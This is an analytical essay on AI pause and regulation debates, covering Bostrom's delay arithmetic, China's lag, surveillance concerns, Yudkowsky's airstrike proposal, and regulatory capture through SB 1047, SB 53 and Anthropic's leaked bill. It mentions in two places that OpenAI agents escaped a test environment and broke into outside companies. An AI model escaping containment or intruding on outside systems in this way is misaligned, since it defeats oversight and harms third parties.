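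If the risk is 20%, Bostrom's method supports a much longer delay than his tables suggest, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. If the risk is 5% and research proceeds at the same rate, the method still supports launching immediately.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, because researchers could then study that system instead of weaker predecessors. A month's pause at that point would therefore improve safety more than a month's pause now. Across his eight scenarios for a late pause, the pause justified by a 20% risk ranges from none to about 16 months. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. Chips and methods may also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends.

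This advice assumes that developers will recognize the right moment and can study the system safely then. Yudkowsky thinks a laboratory could pass a critical threshold without noticing. Testing a system also means running it, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom himself once did so much to promote. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only existing people, and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an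 early launch. This complicates the demand for consent, because people with terminal cancer haven't consented to a pause either.

### Whether China would take the lead

A pause improves safety only if the developers most likely to build a dangerous system take part. If American companies stop and Chinese companies carry on, the danger is only slightly delayed, and it comes from developers over whom the US government has less influence. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire includes work shifting to "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states".

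How soon China could take the lead depends on how far behind it is. The leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, now come mostly from China, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough measure of China's lag. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The newsletter Interconnects estimated a steady gap of about six months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure is probably more reliable.

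Estimates for particular skills go out of date quickly. In May 2026, Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a new flagship model, Kimi K3, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The blogger scaling01 reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

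On these figures, a six-month pause by American companies alone would use up most or all of their lead. The lead may be more durable than the benchmarks suggest. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* describes chip shortages slowing Chinese laboratories and a large American advantage in coding agents that doesn't appear to be shrinking. Catching up is also easier than leading, since a follower can copy what already works. If the leaders stopped, Chinese developers would have to find the next steps themselves and might slow down too.

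The China objection also weakens the argument from lost lives. If Chinese companies would build superintelligence within months of an American pause, its cures would also arrive within months, unless China kept them to itself. So critics who call a pause futile for this reason can't also claim that people would die waiting for cures for as long as it lasted.

Export controls on advanced chips are one reply to the objection. If they keep Chinese developers short of computing power, American companies gain time they could spend on safety. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. It needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. But chip controls don't stop American companies from racing each other, and Bostrom puts the leader's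 advantage at a few months at most.

Most of the advocates' appeals have extended beyond the United States. The 2023 letter addressed all AI labs, the company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted an international effort, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty. The objection applies to these proposals only if China would refuse to join or would cheat.

Bostrom thinks a limited pause might be possible. If American and Chinese projects were evenly matched just as dangerous systems came within reach, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that the biggest AI data centers were idle. Each side would still have a reason to cheat, and a secret project would be most tempting when those systems were closest. Inspections would also get harder each year as AI methods improved, so a six-month pause would be much easier to verify than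 a 20-year one.

The US and China have begun to talk about AI. At a Washington summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how that would work, and Washington was tightening restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). These agreements don't limit what either country may train, but they make it harder to claim that China will never discuss AI safety.

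The case for winning the AI race also depends on what people fear from AI. Those who expect humans to stay in control of superintelligence have good reason to care which government controls it, but those who expect humans to lose control have much less, because an American system that escaped would be as deadly as a Chinese one. Yudkowsky calls superintelligence a technology "which can have no true owner", and on that view winning the race has no benefit.

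### Surveillance and concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, believes that safety rules could themselves cause a catastrophe. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licenses, for developing the most capable models.

Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee that of a computer or a pen. The only way to rule out misuse is to keep the model itself from the public and let people use it through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. But anyone who holds the full model can do far more with it than the service's customers can, including building the next model faster. If AI becomes as powerful as advocates expect, a few companies could end up stronger than any state. People who want power would then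 try to join those companies, bribe their staff or steal their models. Howard thinks this would undo the gains of the Enlightenment.

The argument is strong because it accepts the advocates' own premise. The more powerful AI becomes, the more dangerous it is for a handful of people to control it. But rules aren't the only thing that concentrates control of AI. Howard himself points out that Google already has more data than anyone else, makes its own AI chips and runs its own data centers. Even without licensing, the largest companies would still have most of the computing power.

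His argument also depends on wide access helping defenders more than attackers. He expects most people to use powerful models to create and to protect, much as open-source programmers find and fix flaws in software. That is plausible for software, where a fix can spread within days, but less plausible for engineered diseases, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. If the danger is a system that nobody controls, giving more people the means to build one increases that danger.

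Howard's second objection is that governments could not enforce limits on training without watching everyone. The chips in gaming computers can also train AI, and their owners could link them over the internet to train a model together. He quotes Yo Shavit, an AI policy expert, who wrote that enforcing such rules exhaustively would mean policing people's use of their own computers, which Shavit considered ethically unacceptable.

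Enforcement can be useful without being exhaustive. Howard concedes that organizing thousands of gamers for such a project would be difficult, as would keeping it secret. Inspecting only the largest data centers would still slow down the best-funded developers, who are the most likely to reach superintelligence first. This argument weakens over time, because more efficient methods would force inspectors to look at smaller facilities. The threshold that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest is already only eight chips. A halt lasting decades might therefore need the intrusive monitoring that Howard fears, but a one-year pause would not.

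Bostrom made a related argument in 2019, which he called the vulnerable world hypothesis. He asks what would happen if someone discovered a "black ball", a technology so destructive and easy to use that it would devastate civilization by default. If a few people could kill billions with ordinary equipment, punishing them afterwards would be useless, so states would have to stop them beforehand. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, describes the "freedom tags" Bostrom imagined for this purpose, necklaces with cameras pointing in several directions, whose recordings AI would monitor.

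Critics cite the tags as proof that safety advocates want a surveillance state. Bostrom told Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but observes what it would take to stabilize a vulnerable world. In his conclusion, reproduced in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, he goes a little further and finds a *pro tanto* reason, one that other reasons can outweigh, to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* adds that Bostrom makes the strength of this reason depend on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Critics who leave out that condition are being unfair, but they are right that he counts the ability to watch everyone as an advantage.

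The amount of surveillance that AI would require depends on how cheap the dangerous systems are. If only a few companies can afford to build one, a government can inspect those companies and leave everyone else alone. If anyone can download a model that helps to design a pathogen, a government that wants to prevent every attack has to watch individuals, or at least the laboratories and DNA suppliers they would need. So restricting companies now could spare citizens much surveillance later. Howard's argument doesn't account for this possibility.

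Limits on open-weight models are the hardest case. Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published, so a limit has to apply before release. Ng argued in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) that governments should not pass rules that stifle open-source development. An American ban would achieve less now than it would have then. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and that other developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. A ban that covered only American companies would leave all of these models online and would mainly hurt American developers and the researchers who use their models.

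The same facts are also a problem for opponents of such limits. If open-weight models are four to ten months behind, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will probably be free to download within a year. In that case, safeguards on closed models give people only a few months to prepare.

### What Yudkowsky proposed in TIME

Critics who say enforcement would require state force usually cite Yudkowsky's TIME article of 29 March 2023. He had refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought that was far too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhuman AI under conditions like those at the time, and he listed what governments would have to do to prevent it.

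In a 2023 essay in Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that governments should stop all large AI training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted them to shut down the large computer clusters that train AI, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap over the years as methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also argued that governments should give preventing extinction by AI priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

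Yudkowsky explained two days later that he meant a conventional attack on the data center, not a nuclear one, even if the country that owned it had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He also said he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. Howard wrongly says that Yudkowsky proposed "the threat of nuclear war" to ensure compliance. In the article, the other country is the one that might make that threat. Yudkowsky also did not call for attacks by private individuals. In his additions to the article, he distinguished lawful from unlawful force and pointed out that every law ultimately rests on force.

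That comparison is limited because a law applies to people within a state's territory and a treaty to countries that have signed it, while Yudkowsky would also use force against countries that had refused to sign. He admits that this is extraordinary and cites Israel's destruction of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 as a precedent. In the forum discussion *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, another commenter added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria, which did not lead to war either. But, as a third participant replied, both were attacks by a nuclear power on a country without nuclear weapons, so they are weak precedents for bombing a data center in Russia or China.

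Some of Yudkowsky's sharpest critics shared his worry. One participant wrote that the plan made sense for someone who was 99% sure of doom, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who, like most experts, put the risk below 20%. A rough calculation supports the first claim. Suppose a strike had a 5% chance of starting a war that killed half of humanity. The expected loss would be 2.5% of everyone alive, so the strike would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points to save lives on balance. If the data center were almost certain to kill everyone, the strike would easily meet that threshold. At a 15% risk, it might still meet it, but only if that one data center accounted for much of the danger and nobody built another.

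The attacking governments would also need to know what was being trained. Yudkowsky himself says nobody can calculate the dangerous thresholds in advance. The governments would have to rely on their intelligence services and risk a nuclear war over a building whose contents might be harmless. This is a serious objection to his proposal, but it doesn't apply to advocates who want companies to report their test results.

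### What reporting and testing rules would cost

Lighter rules can also delay AI, but by much less. Suppose a law required tests that held up each new model by a month. Even if AI would eventually prevent every death, a month's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.06% of the people now alive, a twelfth as many as a year's delay. The tests would save more lives than the delay lost, on average, if they cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, that threshold would fall to 0.006 points. A month is also a small part of the American lead over China, though falling a month behind at every release would eventually have a noticeable effect on a company.

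The financial cost depends on what a rule requires. Ng warns that a bad law in a single state could hold back AI across the country, but does not estimate the cost. If a rule required the full-time work of ten employees, at $500,000 a year each, it would cost a company $5 million a year. Howard put the cost of training a leading model in 2023 at about $100million, so the rule would have added 5% to the cost of training one such model a year. The same expense would ruin a start-up with $10 million in the bank, unless the rule applied only to developers of frontier models.

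Such rules can still do harm. Bostrom warns of "safety theater", in which paperwork adds costs, slows useful products and takes up time that staff could have spent on reducing the danger. A requirement to publish a safety plan achieves little if nobody checks whether the company follows it. Bostrom also doubts that legislators could write precise enough criteria for a stricter rule that would require companies to prove a superintelligent system safe before releasing it.

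Reporting rules need very little surveillance, since a company can hand over its test results without anyone inspecting private citizens' computers. Howard supports some of these rules, such as making developers disclose what users need to know about a model. He would also regulate high-risk uses such as medicine, and require disclosure, and in some cases safety checks, before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He would rather make society more resilient than restrict the models, and the later essay "AI as Normal Technology" recommends the same approach. Ng also supports limits on harmful applications.

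They disagree with most advocates about rules that apply before release. Howard argues that a model does nothing until someone uses it, so developing one can't be harmful. OpenAI's escaped agents are a counterexample, because they broke into outside companies during a test, before any customer was involved. Howard could reply that a test is a kind of use, but then his distinction between developing and using a model no longer rules out regulating what companies do inside their own laboratories. Regulators could require those laboratories to test models securely and report such incidents without requiring a license to train a model or banning open weights.

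## Whether safety rules protect the largest AI companies

Even a modest reporting rule costs money, and the leading AI companies can most easily afford it. Critics therefore accuse AI safety advocates of contributing to regulatory capture, knowingly or unwittingly. They argue that fear of AI leads to expensive rules that drive out smaller rivals and leave the market to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Much of this is easy to check, because laws state whom they cover and companies usually have to take a position on them.

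### Where the theory comes from

The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of this argument in 1971, in "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Governments can forbid people to compete, which no company can do. A company gains a lot from a rule that keeps rivals out, while millions of customers pay slightly higher prices and each lose too little to organize against it. Politicians need votes and money, so they tend to side with the few who care a great deal. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

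Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why the public often likes such rules. His example was the laws that closed American liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because their legal competitors had to shut for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public. The bootleggers cared more about the form of the law, because a ban on selling alcohol helped them but an effective ban on drinking would have ruined them. Yandle treats the Baptists as sincere, and his account doesn't imply that alcohol is harmless.

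Later scholars widened the idea of regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. A rule that companies want is not capture if the public also benefits, and neither is a bad rule that legislators came up with themselves. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says capture is likely in AI because the technology changes quickly and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they don't understand AI ask people who do, many of whom work for the companies.

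### How critics applied it to AI

Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in the June 2023 essay in which he called the fear of AI a moral panic. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI vendors and shielded them from start-ups and open-source software. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought they had after the 2008 financial crisis. Congress passed a law then to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks grew larger.

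That October, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture, and said that academics such as Hinton and Bengio were giving the lobbyists ammunition.

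The accusers also had commercial interests. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of capture accusations that suit the accuser's business, and cite Andreessen and LeCun as examples. But a self-interested accusation can be correct, and this one can be tested. If safety rules are a form of capture, we would expect leading companies to ask for them, smaller rivals to bear most of the cost, and fewer new companies to enter the market.

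A company's request for regulation is weak evidence that it wants protection from competitors, because a company that feared its own product would make the same request. The details of the rule are more informative. A company seeking protection would prefer a low threshold, fixed costs and no exemption for small firms, while one worried about the danger would accept a rule that fell mainly on itself.

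### What OpenAI asked for

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the country needed an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Under his proposal, the agency could revoke the license of any company that broke its safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance. Stigler had used licensing as a standard example of how an occupation keeps newcomers out, so critics had good reason to be suspicious when the head of the leading AI company proposed it. Christina Montgomery, IBM's witness at the same hearing, opposed a new agency.

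Altman also told the senators that the rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects. A week later OpenAI wrote that people should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licenses or audits. That would have protected start-ups while they stayed small, but one that tried to overtake OpenAI would eventually have needed permission from an agency that OpenAI had helped to design.

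OpenAI lobbied for less regulation in the EU. In 2022, according to documents obtained by TIME, it urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the AI Act. That label would have brought strict duties, and the final law did not apply it to them. The Act instead puts extra duties on models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that industry had also tried to raise this threshold and widen the law's open-source exemption. Raising the threshold would exempt smaller developers first, so a company that wanted to burden them would be unlikely to ask for it. Mistral, a French start-up, also opposed binding rules for such models.

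By May 2025 Altman had dropped the licensing idea and told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. OpenAI never obtained the license requirement. Critics can see his 2023 testimony as a failed attempt to gain protection, but it may also have been a gesture that carried little risk, since Congress was unlikely to act on it. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

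### Which companies the state laws reach

California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

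The two thresholds are roughly equivalent. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip at the time, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in a large training run, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and would have been exempt.

The positions companies took on SB 1047 don't fit the claim that the bill was an attempt at regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored it along with other nonprofits, and Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei later described the company as "ambivalent" about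 the bill and said it had objected that the bill's threshold was too low.

Opponents had a better argument about open weights. The bill left the original developer with some responsibility for versions of its model that others had modified, unless they spent more than $10 million on further training. Meta might have stopped publishing its weights to avoid that responsibility. Start-ups and universities that built on free models would then have suffered, even though the bill placed no duties on them. OpenAI, which sold access to closed models, would have gained from this, but it opposed the bill.

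Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his reasons was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In effect, he objected that it was too lenient on small developers.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator. Like the earlier bill, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. A smaller company that trains such a model has lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European ones.

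New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Their version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for their most advanced models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that it might threaten smaller companies with multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. One of the bill's sponsors replied that he had written it to leave small companies alone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53.

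| Law | Threshold | OpenAI's position | Anthropic's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Opposed | Sought changes, then cautiously favorable | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | Wanted federal or EU compliance to count | Endorsed | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, after changes | As in SB 53 | Favorable, but wanted a federal law | Favorable, but wanted a federal law | Takes effect in January 2027 |

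SB 53's main duties apply only to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and take in more than $500 million a year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, all far exceed the revenue threshold. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model comes nowhere near the training threshold. Neither did the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 model shook American technology stocks in January 2025 after a training run of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, warns that a ten-person start-up cannot afford rules sized for Anthropic, but SB 53's main duties would apply to that start-up only if it met both thresholds.

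SB 53 fits one part of the capture theory, since a leading company asked for it. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which costs them nothing and forces competitors to catch up. Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 requires. But the competitors that had to catch up were other very large companies. After less than a year, it is hard to tell whether the law has reduced the number of new companies entering the market, and any effect on exempt companies would have to be indirect.

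### What the compute thresholds miss

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses much of the frontier. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer operations than that to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which quotes him, many took "considerably less", and the figures include the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there pointed out that the biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed the threshold. If they do, SB 53 covers Anthropic as a company, but its rules for frontier models do not apply to most of the models it sells.

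This makes SB 53 look weaker than intended, and it may also give the leader an advantage. A developer with better methods needs less computation to reach the same capability. A challenger with worse methods could cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a model no more dangerous than a Claude model below the threshold. The revenue test exempts that challenger from the main duties while it is small, but a law with only a compute test would not.

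Anthropic has said since June 2026 that it wants to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the higher threshold would miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders can't check the comparison, since most laboratories keep their training figures secret, but Anthropic's models would certainly be among those newly covered.

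Sacks objects that the lower threshold would catch small developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. He put the leading models near 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Kaplan's figures showed that most of the year's Claude models were less than ten times above the threshold. Sacks is right that small developers could reach it. By the same arithmetic as before, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million on H100 chips, which many start-ups can raise, and the price falls as chips improve. IT之家 describes the threshold as applying to large AI developers' models. If "large" means something like $500 million in revenue, the law would cover few start-ups, but without such a test Sacks would have a strong case.

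Over time, therefore, cheaper chips bring more small companies over a fixed compute threshold, while better methods let dangerous models stay under it. Raising the threshold helps the small companies but lets more dangerous models through, and lowering it does the opposite. Legislators can avoid that choice by using revenue to decide which companies have duties and using capability tests to decide which models need attention.

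### Capture through weak rules

Companies can also capture policy by keeping rules weak or preventing them, and AI policy experts interviewed in early 2024 worried more about this than about companies using rules against competitors. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using AI rules against competitors, and one of them said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs."

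In 15 of the 17 interviews, people described how companies set the agenda, for instance by spreading arguments against regulation or steering officials toward some problems and away from others. In 13, people mentioned lobbying. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

The sample was small, and people at think tanks and universities may notice missing rules more quickly than excessive ones. One of the reasons they gave is also out of date. An interviewee said that AI companies were not seeking protection from competitors because they had yet to sell their products successfully. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, so it has much more to protect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a reason that has held up better. Although it argues against a central AI regulator,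 it notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage.

The record up to 2025 fits the interviewees' fear better than Andreessen's. OpenAI worked to narrow the AI Act, the biggest companies fought SB 1047, and Anthropic got that bill softened. The industry's largest political spending has also gone toward opposing state AI laws. If companies did corrupt policy in those years, they mostly did it by getting less regulation than the public needed, which gives critics little reason to demand even less.

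### Sacks's attack on Anthropic

On 13 October 2025 Clark published an essay about his hopes and fears for AI. He compared AI systems to a mysterious creature and said that people should be afraid of what they were building. The next day Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fearmongering, and said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

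Clark called the attack perplexing. He said Anthropic had revised its views on regulation after working with start-ups, and that it wanted a single federal standard. In a statement a week later, Amodei pointed to SB 53's $500 million exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

The exemption is a good answer, but the point about customers is only a partial one. Start-ups that build products on Claude are customers, but those that train their own models are competitors, and Anthropic would profit if there were fewer of them. Sacks had a weak case about SB 53 and offered no evidence about Anthropic's intentions. He could more fairly have said that a company that lobbies state governments for rules on its own industry deserves close scrutiny.

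The argument resumed in August 2026, after Amodei was accused on Sacks's podcast of wanting a world in which only Anthropic and the government controlled powerful AI. Amodei answered that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow down the leaders and help smaller competitors. Sacks replied that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that license drivers, would leave models waiting for approval while China went ahead. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), Fortune's AI editor compares the dispute to food safety. Big restaurant chains probably find health rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison helps only if following AI rules is as cheap as passing a kitchen inspection. Opening a restaurant also doesn't require years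 of research and a nine-figure bill for computing power, so the restaurant market was never likely to shrink to five firms.

Anthropic is open to the charge of self-interest on open-weight models, because it has never released one and would gain from rules that made them harder to publish. Masnick (2026), of the technology blog Techdirt, reports that Nvidia organized an open letter against limits on such models in July 2026, and that OpenAI and Google signed it late and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, but Masnick accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes these models good. Nvidia also has a financial interest, since it sells chips to the people who run open-weight models.

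### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei gave his critics stronger grounds for criticism on 12 September 2026, when he proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models. Third, governments would seek a similar agreement with countries such as China. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did.

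The second step resembles a cartel. In a normal cartel, companies agree to produce less so that none has to compete as hard, and here they would agree to improve their products more slowly. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and acknowledged that some forms would need government support for legal reasons. An article in Lawfare argues that fear of antitrust law already discourages labs from working together on safety, and that a joint pause raises this problem most acutely.

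Anthropic was also ahead in the AI race at the time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and accepts that his concern may be sincere. But he objects to letting the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public help set the pace. Altman and Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main rivals, both welcomed the plan. That could mean they share Amodei's fear, or that a slower race suits everyone already in it.

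Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on what the limit applies to. Suppose one company is six months behind another and both improve at the same rate. If a rule halves both their speeds, the follower needs a year to get where the leader is today, and it never catches up. If the rule stops the leader for six months at a safety checkpoint and lets the follower continue, the lead disappears. In August Amodei said Anthropic preferred the second kind, which would restrain only the very best models and would hurt "the business interests of the frontier labs". A month later he gave an assurance that nobody would have to sacrifice commercial advantage, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement unless he meant only that the leading companies would keep their positions relative to each other.

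OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that any company could adopt by itself. Each laboratory would commit not to pass them until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough. Pachocki would define the limits partly by a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The leading company would reach such limits first, so they would restrict it before its competitors. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that loss doesn't capture the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A laboratory could therefore stay within a loss limit and still make its models much more capable.

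In November, Amodei (2026) asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves. Such a law would partly address Karpf's worry, because legislators would set the terms. It would also give Anthropic a strong reason to influence those legislators. By then, a leaked draft had shown what the company had asked Congress for.

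### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Independent evaluators would examine the companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

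Sacks said the next day that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But he warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" because it set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

Safety advocates were angrier than Sacks, and for the opposite reason, because they thought the bill demanded too little of Anthropic. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

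The draft would also have made a dangerous model hard to stop. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block it, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that blocking a model would probably become harder than it is under existing law.

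The draft did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. This is hard to reconcile with the worry Amodei had expressed in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions were too slow to keep pace with AI.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft. He said that it turned ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language, that a few congressional offices had received it, and that it left out some things Anthropic wanted. He said ideas from the pacing essay were too new to include. He admitted that the language on state laws was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why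 Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argued that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for, and that Anthropic had offered a weak starting point for negotiations.

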